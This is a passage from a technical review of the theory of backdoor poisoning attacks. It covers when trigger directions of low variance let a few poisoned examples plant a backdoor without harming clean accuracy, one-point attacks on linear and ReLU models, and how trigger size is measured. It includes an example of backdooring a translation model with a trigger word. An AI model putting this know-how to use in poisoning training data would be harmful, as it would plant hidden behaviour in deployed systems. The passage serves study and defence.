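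In Theorem 3, φ stays fixed as n grows, so the number of poisoned examples grows in proportion to n. If an attacker can add only a fixed number of examples, φ shrinks as n grows, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments on language models.

The overlap does not rule out such attacks. Along an eigenvector, poisoned inputs outnumber clean ones at the center of the triggered data once the trigger is longer than √(2 ln((1 − φ)/φ)) standard deviations. This threshold is 1.7 standard deviations for φ = 20%, 3.0 for 1% and 4.3 for 0.01%. Against an ideal learner, an attacker would therefore need only a somewhat longer trigger to make up for using far less poison.

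The difficulty is the estimation term, R/φ. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that with a single poisoned example this term becomes n times R, which can quickly make the bound useless. If R falls like n^(−1/2), for instance, the bound grows like √n. A large upper bound leaves open whether the attack succeeds.

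Wang and colleagues leave the case of a vanishing φ open. They conjecture that the answer depends on both the clean distribution and the learning algorithm, and give nearest-neighbour prediction as an example. If a model averages the labels of the 50 nearest training points and only 10 training points are poisoned, those 10 supply at most a fifth of the labels it averages, however few clean points lie near them.

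### A learner that copes with the mixture

The theorem also requires the learner to estimate the poisoned mixture about as well as it would estimate clean data. Wang and colleagues argue that this is nearly always true, because the mixture is just another distribution to learn, and the best estimate for it usually belongs to the same broad class of functions as the best estimate for clean data, such as functions with a limited slope.

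This is plausible for kernel smoothing, nearest neighbours and other methods that can approximate any reasonable function with enough data, but less so for a linear classifier. If the model can't represent anything close to the best estimate on the mixture, R does not go to zero and the bounds stop being useful. Linear models therefore need the separate explanation from least squares, which complements this one.

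Even for a flexible method, the requirement that clean and triggered data not overlap concerns what happens as the amount of data grows. A kernel smoother whose averaging window is much wider than the trigger averages clean and triggered points together, even though their distributions hardly overlap. It can separate them only once there are enough data to justify a narrower window.

### How much can the constant hide?

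Peinemann and colleagues object to the definition of success because it allows the risk on triggered inputs to be any constant multiple of the clean risk. If the constant is very large, an attack could meet the definition even though the backdoor hardly works. For example, if the clean risk is 0.001 and the constant is 500, the risk on triggered inputs could be 0.5.

The constant does not grow with n, so if the clean risk goes to zero as n grows, as Theorem 3 assumes, the risk on triggered inputs must go to zero too. This implies a high attack success rate because, with squared loss, the share of triggered inputs to which the model gives a class 1 probability above one half is at most four times the risk on those inputs.

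But getting close to the limit can take a lot of data. To offset a constant of 100, the clean risk has to fall by a factor of 100. Wang and colleagues mention a typical rate of n^(−2/(d+2)) for inputs with d coordinates. At this rate, an attacker would need 10,000 times as many examples with two-dimensional data, and a trillion times as many with ten dimensions. If the model is too simple for its clean risk to go to zero, the definition guarantees very little.

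Theorem 1 is more informative than the definition here because most of its constants are explicit. At φ = 5%, the risk on triggered inputs is at most 20R + 40H. This bound guarantees a 90% success rate on those inputs only if R + 2H is at most 0.00125, which can be checked when R and H are known. How R compares with the clean model's risk is still unknown, because the theory assumes only that they shrink at the same rate.

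### From distance to density

Several of the same researchers had earlier proposed a less quantitative version of this idea, which they called the adaptability hypothesis. In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied classical kernel-based models and proposed that, in an effective attack, adding the poisoned data hardly changes the predictions on the original data if the two datasets are far apart. They suggested that this also holds for deep networks.

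In kernel smoothing, distance between poisoned and clean data helps the attacker because training points near an input have the most weight in its prediction. With a Gaussian kernel, a training point five bandwidths away has less than 0.0004% of the weight of one right next to the input, so distant poison barely affects the average for a clean input. Near the poison, distant clean points have similarly little weight, so the model predicts the attacker's label. In a least-squares fit, by contrast, distance increases a point's leverage.

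As Peinemann and colleagues summarize it, the theorem behind the hypothesis covers kernel smoothing on Gaussian data. As n goes to infinity, a strong enough trigger can make up for a small share of poisoned data without harming clean predictions or causing errors on triggered inputs. This agrees with the calculation for the ideal learner, where a slightly longer trigger offsets a large drop in φ.

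Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, dropped both the Gaussian assumption and the fixed trigger. Their attacker can change each input differently, and there can be any number of classes. They assume the victim learns the best possible prediction from the poisoned data, on the grounds that large networks can approximate almost any function.

They define two losses for the attacker. L₁ is the average increase, over clean inputs, in the probability that the model gives to the attacker's class. L₂ is the average probability, over triggered inputs, that it gives to all other classes. Both depend on the density ratio r(x) = p(x)/q(x), where q is now the density of triggered inputs under whatever changes the attacker makes. Let g(x) be the probability that a clean input at x does not belong to the attacker's class. Then

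L₁ = average over clean inputs of g(x)·φ/(φ + (1 − φ)r(x)),

L₂ = average over triggered inputs of g(x)·(1 − φ)r(x)/(φ + (1 − φ)r(x)).

L₁ is small if r is large wherever there are clean inputs, and L₂ is small if r is small wherever there are triggered ones. Both conditions are easier to meet if the attacker moves triggered inputs to places where clean data are rare. Because of the factor g, overlap does not hurt the attacker where clean inputs already belong to the attacker's class, just as in the two-class case.

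Wang, Li and Wong introduce L₁ and L₂ as separate goals, but the fraction in L₁ is the poisoned share w(x), and L₂ equals L₁ times (1 − φ)/φ. So for an ideal learner and a fixed φ, any change to the triggers that lowers one also lowers the other.

For a Gaussian class and a trigger of fixed length, the lowest-density point that the trigger can reach from the mean lies along the covariance eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, so choosing a direction by low density or by low variance gives the same result. For other distributions, the two criteria can give opposite results. Suppose class 1 consists of two tight groups at −3 and +3 on one axis, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance along this axis is about 9, which could easily be the largest of any direction. But a trigger of length 3 along it moves the left group to 0 and the right group to 6, both 15 standard deviations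 from the nearest clean class 1 group. If no other class is there, a flexible model could learn this backdoor almost perfectly. A trigger of length 6 would work less well because it would move the left group exactly onto the right one.

A linear classifier could not learn the shorter trigger either. Its score rises or falls steadily along the axis, so it can't give one label to points at −3 and 3 and the other to points at 0 and 6.

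## What happens in directions the clean data never use?

If the clean data have zero variance along v, with every clean input at 0 in that direction, they lie on a flat sheet, and any trigger along v, however short, moves an input off it. In the least-squares formula, the clean data then contribute nothing to S_v, which leaves only the ridge penalty λ. For an ideal learner, clean and triggered inputs no longer overlap.

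### Weights that clean examples cannot constrain

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study linear classifiers on inputs with d coordinates when all the clean inputs lie in a subspace of only s dimensions. Let θ* be weights in that subspace that classify every clean input correctly, and let v be at right angles to it. Adding tv to θ* leaves every clean score as it was, because clean inputs have no component along v. But a triggered input x + αv now scores

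(θ* + tv)ᵀ(x + αv) = θ*ᵀx + tα.

If every clean score is at least −B, any t above B/α gives every triggered input the label +1. The same linear classifier is then right on all clean inputs and wrong on all triggered inputs whose true label is −1. Manoj and Blum call this "learning two classifiers in one".

Training still has to find such a classifier. The learner picks any classifier that makes no errors on the training set, and the attacker adds enough poison that every classifier it could pick mislabels most new triggered inputs. Up to a constant factor, this takes (d + ln(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples, where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail and δ is the probability of an unlucky sample. This number does not depend on how many clean examples there are, so the poisoning fraction can be arbitrarily small if the clean dataset is large enough. For images with 784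 pixels and ε = 5%, however, the attacker still needs about 16,000 poisoned examples, before the constant factor.

The attacker does not need to know the subspace, because a random unit vector has, on average, only s/d of its squared length inside it. For s = 10 and d = 1,000, that is 1%. Manoj and Blum prove that a random trigger works if d is at least of order s·ln(s/δ)/γ², where γ is the distance between the clean inputs and the decision boundary.

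### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum extend this to other kinds of classifier by defining the memorisation capacity of a learning problem. This is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs that the model can label in any combination, with one label per set, while still agreeing with the true classifier on clean data with probability 1. Clean inputs must have zero probability of falling in any of these sets, because otherwise one of the set's two possible labels would cause errors on clean data.

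For linear classifiers on data in an s-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least d − s. The capacity never exceeds the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. In their setting, a backdoor attack is possible exactly when the capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that the attacker's triggers can produce. A capacity of k allows k different backdoors at once. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates these results.

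If the clean data fill a convex region on both sides of the true boundary, a linear classifier has no spare capacity, because any tilt of the boundary would put some clean inputs on the wrong side. A more flexible classifier can have spare capacity even then. In Manoj and Blum's example, a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 can switch labels more often than the true classifier does. Two extra switches are enough to give a single point the wrong label, and a single point has probability zero under uniform data. So an unused direction is sufficient for spare capacity, but not necessary.

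### Any trigger length, with enough data

Wang and colleagues do not assume a linear model. Their Theorem 4 covers clean data that take the same single value along v in both classes, so no trigger along v can move one class onto the other. The overlap term H in their upper bounds is then zero for every trigger length, and the bounds reduce to R/(1 − φ) for clean inputs and R/φ for triggered ones, where R is the poisoned model's risk on the mixture it was trained on. If R shrinks as fast as a clean model's risk, every trigger with α > 0 meets their definition of success at a fixed φ.

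Theorem 5 extends the result to generative models, which learn a distribution over outputs, such as images or sentences, for each input. The attacker pairs triggered inputs with outputs of their choice. No poisoned example lies on the sheet that contains the clean inputs, so the ideal distribution of outputs for a clean input does not change. As in Theorem 4, the result also requires the model to learn the mixture well enough.

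Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a diffusion model that draws a handwritten digit when given a label from 0 to 9. They added a new label, 10, and paired it with images of a 7 that had a square in the corner. The model learned to draw these images and still drew the original digits, with a mean squared error below 0.01 for both. They also trained a translation model to output a chosen word whenever the input contained "Brunson". This worked more than 96% of the time and lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by 0.3%. Both results fit the theorem, but neither experiment compares the trigger with one in a direction that the clean data use.

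### A single poisoned point

Peinemann and colleagues prove that one poisoned point can be enough. Their attacker knows the training algorithm, the ridge penalty, the number n of clean points and bounds on the clean inputs and scores, but none of the data. The poisoned point is αv itself, with no ordinary input underneath, and its label is +1. For classification, the learner minimizes

(λ/2)‖θ‖² + Σ max(0, 1 − margin).

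The second term is the hinge loss, which is zero for any point with a margin of at least 1. At the optimum, λθ equals the sum of label times input over the points whose margin is below 1. (Points with a margin of exactly 1 may count in part.)

Suppose that the poisoned point still scores below 1 at the optimum. It is then part of this sum, and taking the inner product of both sides with αv gives

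λ·(score of the poisoned point) = α² + (clean contribution).

Let ℓ be the length of the longest clean input, and let τ be the largest cosine, in absolute value, between v and any clean input. The clean contribution is then at least −nτℓα. Since the left side is below λ, we get λ > α² − nτℓα. A long enough poisoned point makes this impossible, so it must score at least 1. The required length is

α > ½(nτℓ + √(n²τ²ℓ² + 4λ)).

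If the clean inputs have components along v, this length grows with n, because in the worst case every clean point pulls the weights in the opposite direction. When they have none, τ is 0 and the condition becomes α > √λ, which does not depend on n or ℓ.

For example, for a random direction in a space of 784 pixels and 1,000 clean images, τ is below about 0.16 with 99% probability. At that value, the formula requires a poisoned point about 160 times as long as the longest clean image. With 100,000 images, the bound on τ rises to about 0.19 and the required ratio to about 19,000. In an unused direction with λ = 1, any length above 1 is enough in both cases.

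For squared loss, the pull of the poisoned point weakens as its score approaches its label. To bring the score within ε of a label B in an unused direction, the theorem requires a length above √(λ(B − ε)/ε), which again does not contain n. With B = 1, this is 3√λ for ε = 0.1 and about 10√λ for ε = 0.01.

To trigger the backdoor at test time, the attacker adds B copies of the poisoned point to an input. The poisoned point scores at least 1, so this raises the input's score by at least B, which is enough if clean scores never fall below −B. The trigger is therefore B times as long as the poisoned point, or five times as long if the lowest clean score is −5. In regression, the attacker wants an exact output, so they also need to query the poisoned model to set the trigger's strength.

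### Why the clean predictions stay the same

In an unused direction, the poisoned point does not change the linear model's score on any clean input. Peinemann and colleagues prove this by splitting the weights into tv and a remainder u at right angles to v. Clean scores depend only on u, and the poisoned score depends only on t. The ridge penalty splits as well, since ‖θ‖² = ‖u‖² + t². For hinge loss, the total is

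[(λ/2)‖u‖² + clean loss at u] + [(λ/2)t² + max(0, 1 − αt)],

and training minimizes each bracket separately. A clean model has no weight along v, because that would add to the penalty without improving any prediction. The first bracket is therefore the clean model's own objective, and u is the clean model. The same argument works for squared loss.

Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding a column of zeros to their datasets and poisoning that column. On 100 random test inputs, the clean and poisoned models' predictions agreed to two decimal places in every setting. This confirms the algebra, although they had created the unused direction themselves.

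The exact split holds only if the poisoned point contains nothing but the trigger. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the trigger is added to a real image x, whose score is uᵀx + αt, so u and t are no longer independent. In least squares without a ridge penalty, t can remove the whole residual of one such image without changing the clean scores. With several images, t can remove only the average residual, and the false labels also change the other weights. An intercept also prevents the split, because clean and poisoned points share it. The theorem therefore requires the clean data to have zero mean along v as well as no variance, since a pixel with the value 1 in every image has no variance but would act as an intercept.

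When clean data do vary along the trigger, Peinemann and colleagues have a weaker guarantee for general predictors, which they adapt from Wang and colleagues:

risk on clean inputs ≤ R/(1 − 1/n).

For n = 1,000, the factor is about 1.001. The bound has no overlap term because the ideal prediction changes only at the poisoned point, and a clean input has zero probability of landing exactly there. But the bound doesn't show that R is small, and a linear model with one very distant training point might fit the mixture badly. The bound also assumes that the training points are independent draws, each with a 1/n chance of being poisoned, so about 37% of training sets would contain no poison. Raising the chance to 3/n reduces this to 5% and barely changes the bound.

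### ReLU networks

A ReLU network passes its input through several layers of weights and replaces negative values with zero after each layer except the last. Peinemann and colleagues extend the one-point attack to ReLU networks with very wide layers, no intercepts, and weights that move only a little from their random starting values during training. They prove that the network eventually gives a poisoned point in a random direction a score close to its label, provided the point is long enough.

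The required length again contains a worst-case sum over the n clean points, this time with a term for each layer. An unused input direction removes only the first of these terms. According to the paper's formula for a wide random layer, two inputs at right angles have a cosine of about 0.32 after one layer and about 0.49 after two. The poisoned point and the clean data therefore overlap inside the network even if they do not overlap at the input, and the required length still grows with n. This growth may only reflect the worst-case proof, since a real network could need a much shorter length.

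The backdoor trigger in this proof relies on the model having no intercepts, which means that multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies its score by the same number. If the attacker adds β copies of the poisoned point to an image x, the resulting score is β times the score of the poisoned point with x/β added to it. When β is large, x/β changes the poisoned point only slightly, so the trigger overwhelms the image and the score stays positive.

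### Results on seven datasets

Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on seven datasets, with ten random splits of each. They used linear models with λ = 1 and, for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Covertype, ReLU networks with three or five hidden layers.

| Dataset | Task | Training points | Values per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | even or odd digit | 1,000 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | vehicle or animal | 50,000 | 3,072 |
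| Covertype | even or odd forest type | about 50,000 | 54 |
| Spambase | spam or not | about 2,000 | 57 |
| Phishing | phishing site or not | about 5,000 | 30 |
| Parkinsons | motor impairment, from voice | about 2,000 | 19 |
| Abalone | age, from measurements | about 2,000 | 8 |

In all five classification tasks, one poisoned point was enough for a 100% attack success rate. Accuracy on clean inputs dropped modestly in some cases. In the two regression tasks, attackers who could not query the model hit their target value less accurately.

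The lengths were far below those given by the worst-case formulas. On Spambase, CIFAR-10 and Parkinsons, the poisoned point was no longer than the longest clean input. The test trigger was also within that limit on Spambase, but on CIFAR-10 it was about four times as long as the longest clean image, so every triggered input was at least three times as long as any clean one. A filter could easily detect such inputs, but Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detection aside.

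Apart from the check with the added column of zeros, the attacks used random directions. These attacks show that one poisoned point can be enough without an unused direction, but they don't show how much an unused direction would have helped.

### How short can the trigger be?

Theorem 4 allows arbitrarily short triggers, while the one-point theorem asks for a length of √λ. The difference comes from the ridge penalty. With m copies of the point αv in an unused direction, the hinge loss and the penalty together give a weight along v of

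t = mα/λ or 1/α, whichever is smaller.

The weight is largest at α = √(λ/m), where it equals √(m/λ). As in least squares, both shorter and longer poisoned points give a smaller weight. The test trigger must therefore have a length of at least B√(λ/m) to flip an input that scores −B, whatever training strength the attacker chooses.

More poison lowers this limit, but a larger training set may leave it unchanged. Suppose the developer increases λ in proportion to the size of the training set, as happens when the penalty is added to an average loss instead of a sum. If λ is 0.0001 per training point and φ is 1%, the limit is 0.1·B for a training set of any size. This is consistent with Theorem 4, because a fixed penalty per training point prevents the model from fitting the mixture ever more closely, so R does not go to zero as n grows.

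Rescaling the data can remove this obstacle. If a developer divides each coordinate by its standard deviation in the poisoned training set, a coordinate that only the poisoned points use will have a variance of one. At φ = 1%, this makes the trigger about ten units long, whatever its original length.

Limiting how steeply the model's predictions can change has a similar effect to the penalty. If the estimated probability of class 1 can change by at most L per unit of distance, a trigger shorter than 1/(2L) cannot lower it from 1 to below one half. Wang and colleagues assume that the poisoned mixture is about as easy to learn as clean data. But the best estimate on the mixture may have to fall from 1 to 0 over the trigger's length, α, which requires a slope of at least 1/α. This minimum is finite for any one trigger but grows without limit as triggers get shorter.

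The theorem therefore holds for each trigger length separately, and shorter triggers need more data. For example, if a trigger is half as long, a kernel smoother's averaging window is halved to suit it. When the clean data spread over ten dimensions, keeping the same number of examples in each window then takes about 1,000 times as many examples overall.

Manoj and Blum prove a related result for linear classifiers. Suppose the learner allows only weights of length up to 1/γ, which is just enough to give every clean input a margin of 1. To fit the clean and poisoned data with that margin, the weights must give a −1 input a score of −1 or less without the trigger and at least +1 with it. But a trigger no longer than γ can change the score by at most 1. With enough clean and poisoned examples, no permitted weights fit them all, so the learner can detect that something is wrong with the data.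 The result does not prove that the attack fails, since the weights with the lowest loss might still misclassify many triggered inputs.

Wang and colleagues also found in experiments on MNIST that faint triggers are harder to learn. They set a 2-by-2 patch in the lower-right corner, which is dark in clean digits, to various brightness levels and poisoned 5% of the training data. The attack succeeded 72% of the time at a brightness of 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, 91% at 3, 97% at 10 and 99% at 30. The faintest trigger also reduced clean accuracy the most, to 82%, compared with 99% at a brightness of 30. We would expect this if the network had trouble telling clean images from triggered ones. At a brightness of 5, increasing the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1% to 1% raised the success rate from 41% to 92%.

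### Are any directions in real data exactly unused?

Wang and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that low-rank data, which have unused directions, are particularly common in high dimensions. Peinemann and colleagues suggest some possible examples: unused pixels, attributes that never change, and images that occupy only a lower-dimensional surface. Neither paper measures how often directions are completely unused.

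Unused pixels are plausible for MNIST, where the background is digitally blank. In photographs, sensor noise alone would give nearly every pixel some variance.

Clean data that lie on a lower-dimensional surface may still leave no direction unused, because the surface may be curved. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional, but its points vary in every direction of the plane. If a trigger shifts the circle slightly, the new circle crosses the old one at only two points. An ideal learner with unlimited data could therefore still separate clean from triggered inputs, but a linear classifier could not, because it would need an unused direction.

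A direction can also look unused only because the training set is small. For example, 1,000 color images with 3,072 values each span at most 1,000 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,072 dimensions that the training images don't use. Poisoning one of these directions doesn't change the scores of the clean training images, but it would change the scores of any new images that vary along it.

The theories differ on how much a tiny variance matters. For a linear classifier, Manoj and Blum's capacity can drop to zero as soon as the data have any thickness. In Wang and colleagues' Gaussian result, the minimum trigger length grows gradually, in proportion to s_v. The effect is also gradual in least squares, because S_v = n·s_v² + λ. With 50,000 clean points and λ = 1, the clean data contribute as much to S_v as the ridge penalty does when s_v is about 0.0045, or roughly one brightness level out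 of 255. A direction with much less variation than that is effectively unused, although with 100 times as much data the threshold would be ten times lower.

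## Does the advantage depend on how a trigger's size is measured?

The advantage does depend on how a trigger's size is measured. Wang et al. and Flynn et al. prove that low-variance directions have the advantage by comparing triggers of equal Euclidean length. If the triggers instead have equal length in standard deviations, the advantage disappears in least squares without a penalty, and high-variance directions have the advantage when a ridge penalty is added.

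### Changing the units of the inputs

Suppose a developer multiplies every input x by an invertible matrix M before training. M could convert inches to centimetres, or it could whiten the data. Any weights θ for the old inputs have a counterpart (M⁻¹)ᵀθ for the new ones, and this counterpart gives every input the same score as before:

((M⁻¹)ᵀθ)ᵀ(Mx) = θᵀM⁻¹Mx = θᵀx.

The squared loss depends on the weights only through the scores, so the best weights for the old inputs turn into the best weights for the new ones, and no prediction changes. *Testing axial symmetry in multivariate location-scale linear regression* (2026) gives the same rule for least-squares weights. The proof doesn't use the shape of the loss, so it also covers unpenalized logistic regression, provided there is a single best fit.

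*Fitting very flexible models* (2021) points out that least-squares predictions do not depend on the features' units when there are fewer features than examples. With more features than examples, many weight vectors fit equally well. A common choice is the shortest, and which one is shortest depends on the units.

If M whitens the data, a trigger that is k standard deviations long becomes a vector of length k. The whitened data vary equally in every direction, so directions differ only in their angle to the class difference. For Gaussian data and least squares without a penalty, two triggers with the same length in standard deviations and the same angle after whitening therefore work equally well on average over random training sets.

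The overlap argument leads to the same conclusion for an ideal learner, because the overlap between clean and triggered Gaussian data depends only on the trigger's length in standard deviations. That conclusion may not hold for a kernel smoother with limited data, because the smoother weights training points by their Euclidean distance.

### One standard deviation along each axis

In the example with 100 clean points, the sums of squares are 400 along the long axis and 4 along the thin one. A trigger of one standard deviation has length 2 on the long axis and 0.2 on the thin one. One poisoned point of that length, with a residual of 1, moves the weight by 2/404 ≈ 0.005 on the long axis and 0.2/4.04 ≈ 0.05 on the thin one.

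The weight on the thin axis still changes ten times as much, but the test trigger there is only a tenth as long. The trigger's effect on an input's score is the weight change multiplied by the trigger's length, which is 1/101 ≈ 0.0099 on either axis. The thin axis also loses its second advantage, because the ratio of the trigger's effect to the typical change in clean scores is now 1 on both axes.

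With a ridge term of 4, the effect is 4/408 ≈ 0.0098 on the long axis and 0.04/8.04 ≈ 0.0050 on the thin one. When both triggers have length 1, the same ridge term gives the opposite order, with an effect 45 times as large on the thin axis as on the long one.

To see why, let both the poisoned point and the test trigger be k standard deviations long. The effect on the score is then

k²r / (n + λ/s_v² + k²).

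The penalty acts like adding λ/s_v² clean points. In the example, that is one point on the long axis and 100 on the thin axis, where it takes a larger weight to produce the same change in score.

*Characterizing the invariances of learning algorithms using category theory* (2019) uses a single input b, whose label is 1, to show that rescaling the input changes ridge regression's predictions. The fitted weight is b/(b² + λ). Multiplying the input by c changes the weight to bc/(b²c² + λ), but to keep the predictions unchanged, it would have to be the old weight divided by c. The two are equal only if λ = 0 or the size of the input stays the same. Rotating the data doesn't change ridge regression's predictions, because it doesn't change the length of the weight vector.

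Some penalties preserve the invariance. *Fitted value shrinkage* (2023) proposes one that shrinks the model's scores on the training data instead of its weights, and reports results comparable to ridge regression. Under such a penalty, the two triggers of one standard deviation would tie again.

### Standardising is not whitening

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls ridge regression's dependence on units an obvious problem and notes that people usually standardise the inputs first. Standardising an input means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

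For the flat cigar, standardising does the same as whitening, because the cigar lies along the coordinate axes. A ridge term of 4 then counts as four extra clean points on each axis, and triggers one standard deviation long have the same effect on every axis. But an attacker may instead be limited to a Euclidean length of 1 in the original units. With standard deviations taken from the clean data, a trigger of that length is five standard deviations long on the thin axis. Its effect is 25/129 ≈ 0.19, compared with 0.11 when the developer applies the same ridge term to the raw data, so standardising removes most of the protection that the penalty gave.

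Standardising does not make the cigar turned by 45 degrees any rounder. Both pixels have the same standard deviation, 1.42, so dividing by it shrinks the cloud equally in every direction. The variances along the cigar's long and short axes fall from 4 and 0.04 to 1.98 and 0.02, still a ratio of 100 to 1. Only whitening, which uses the correlation between the pixels, makes this cloud round.

When comparing four attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Wang and colleagues divide the change in each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation. The scaled change was larger in low-variance coordinates than in others for three of the attacks: WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and two "adaptive" attacks designed to make poisoned images hard to separate from clean ones. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that these three attacks are more effective than the fourth,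 BadNets, which puts a patch in the corner of the image.

This is weak evidence. A trigger that changes every coordinate by the same amount would produce the same pattern, because the divisor is smaller where the variance is low. The success rates do not favour the three attacks either. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, tested all four on CIFAR-10 at two poisoning fractions each. BadNets succeeded 100% of the time at both fractions, and the other three succeeded between 30% and 98.5% of the time. But the adaptive attacks also try to avoid detection, so these figures are not a controlled test of direction.

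### Triggers that mix several eigenvectors

Most real triggers, including corner patches, are not eigenvectors of C. For least squares with a ridge penalty, Flynn and colleagues show that a trigger's direction affects the trigger alignment h_v only through vᵀRv, provided the trigger is nearly orthogonal to the class signal. Here R is the matrix (λI + τC)⁻¹, and τ is positive and does not depend on the trigger. For triggers of the same length, h_v increases with vᵀRv.

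Let c_i be the component of v along the i-th eigenvector, whose variance is s_i². Since v has length 1, the squares c_i² add up to 1, and

vᵀRv = Σ c_i²/(λ + τs_i²).

This is a weighted average of 1/(λ + τs_i²), and the low-variance components can account for most of it. If 10% of a trigger's squared length lies in directions with variance 0.01, the rest lies in directions with variance 1, and the penalty is negligible, the average is 0.9 + 10 = 10.9, in units of 1/τ. The low-variance 10% contributes over nine tenths of that. The trigger's overall variance, vᵀCv, is still 0.901, and an eigenvector with that variance would give only 1.1.

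A mixed trigger never does worse on this measure than an eigenvector with the same overall variance, because 1/(λ + τs²) is a convex function of s². A corner patch probably benefits because neighbouring pixels in photographs are correlated, so the contrast between the patch and its surroundings should lie partly in low-variance directions, even if each pixel in the patch varies a lot.

The trigger also disturbs clean scores less than its overall variance suggests. Flynn and colleagues show that it adds β_v·h_v² to the variance of the scores, where β_v = vᵀRCRv/(vᵀRv)². Without a penalty, β_v is 1/(vᵀC⁻¹v). For a single brightened pixel in the turned cigar, this is 0.08, while the pixel's own variance is 2.02.

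The reversal from the 100-point example also appears in this formula. When the test trigger is the same as the training trigger, its effect on the score, αh_v, increases with α²·vᵀRv. For an eigenvector trigger of k standard deviations, this quantity is

k²/(τ + λ/s_v²).

It is larger when s_v is larger. So among triggers that have equal length in standard deviations and are nearly orthogonal to the class signal, the best is the one along which clean data vary most. If λ is close to zero, the choice among these triggers hardly matters.

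### Images

Pixel values share a unit and a range, so Euclidean length at least weights them equally. Flynn and colleagues scale pixels to between 0 and 1 and use a test trigger of length 0.5. Their 2-by-2 patch covers 12 values, three color values for each pixel, and changes each value by 0.14, or 37 brightness levels out of 255. A trigger of the same length spread evenly over all 3,072 values in the image would change each by about two levels.

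If the attacker can instead change each number by at most ε, the longest trigger in direction v has length ε divided by the largest absolute value among v's entries. This is 3.5ε for the patch and 55ε for the evenly spread trigger. The two triggers would then be equally long in standard deviations only if the clean data's standard deviation were about 16 times smaller in the patch's direction than in the evenly spread trigger's.

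In measurements by Tajalli and colleagues, which of two common triggers is smaller depends on the measure used. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch has a Euclidean length of 2.84, while Blend, which lays a faint second picture over the whole image, has a length of 4.92. But the patch changes a single pixel value by as much as 0.81, and Blend changes none by more than 0.19. For one of the adaptive attacks, the trigger has a Euclidean length of 2.06 in training and 6.77 at test time, so the size an inspector measures also depends on whether the image comes from training or testing.

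None of these measures reliably predicts whether a person would notice the trigger. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had people strengthen a change to a photograph until they could just see it. The analysis covered 42 participants, three photographs and ten patterns of change. For a photograph of a macaw, the median length of a just-visible change was about 1,049 for a pattern computed to fool a network, and about 4,402 when every pixel value changed by the same amount. The position of a change also mattered. Participants noticed a change to 288 red values at a median of 37 brightness levels when the values lay around a cat's eyes, and at 62 when they were scattered at random.

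Sen and colleagues also tested other measures, including the structural similarity index and the distance between activations in a network's last hidden layer. None matched the participants' judgements. The participants could compare each image with the original, which a real inspector often cannot do. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a different network-based distance, LPIPS, which normalises the activations before comparing them. Earlier work had found that this approach correlates well with human judgements of similarity.

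*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the more extreme example of slightly shifting or rotating an image, which is almost invisible but can be a very large change when measured in pixel values. The pixel change differs from image to image, so the theory, which assumes a fixed trigger αv, does not cover it.

### Tables and embeddings

In a table, Euclidean length can depend on arbitrary units. Suppose age has a standard deviation of 10 years and income has a standard deviation of £10,000. Age is then the low-variance column. If the table instead gives the same incomes in millions of pounds, their standard deviation is 0.01, and income becomes the low-variance column.

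Research on test-time attacks on tables has moved towards measuring changes in standard deviations. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) argues that limits on Euclidean length and similar measures don't keep altered rows consistent with the rest of the table, partly because they ignore correlations between columns. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) proposes Mahalanobis length instead. *TabAttackBench* (2025) treats a row as an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance from the data exceeds a cutoff, which is about 4.3 for ten columns and a 5% significance level. An attacker who has to stay below such a cutoff gains nothing from low variance itself, and a ridge penalty on the raw columns would make a low-variance direction a worse choice.

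Natural units still matter if the attacker's limits are set in those units. For example, an attacker might be able to misstate an income by £1,000 without raising suspicion, but an age by only one year, so each column has its own limit.

Wang and colleagues allow the input x to be an embedding, the list of numbers that a network computes from an image before its final layer. Euclidean length in an embedding has no fixed meaning, since a network could double one of these numbers and halve the next layer's weights on it without changing any output. The attacker also edits pixels rather than the embedding. If a small change δ to the pixels moves the embedding by Jδ, for some matrix J, then a pixel trigger αv has length α√(vᵀJᵀC⁻¹Jv) in standard deviations of the embedding, where C is the embedding's covariance matrix. The best pixel pattern therefore depends on both how strongly the network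 amplifies it and the variance of the embedding.

### What comes from the data and what from the attacker's limits

Let ℓ(v) be the longest trigger that the attacker can use in direction v, in training and at test time. In Flynn and colleagues' least-squares model, the trigger that raises scores most is the one with the largest

ℓ(v)²·vᵀRv,

again among directions nearly orthogonal to the class signal. The clean data and the penalty determine vᵀRv, which is always largest in the direction of least variance. The attacker's circumstances determine ℓ(v). The theorems about low-variance directions assume that ℓ(v) is the same in every direction, which is a claim about the attacker and not about the data.

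In the macaw photograph, one pattern could be 4.2 times as long as the other before people noticed it. If triggers were limited by visibility and the penalty were negligible, the formula implies that the less visible pattern would be the better trigger unless its variance were more than about 18 times the other's.

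## Does the explanation carry over to deep networks?

The direct evidence that the explanation carries over to deep networks comes from only one experiment, on one network and one pair of image classes. Triggers in low-variance directions worked best in that experiment, as the linear theory predicts. The theories of deep networks discussed here support parts of the explanation, but none proves it for the networks that developers train in practice.

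### Twenty trigger directions in one network

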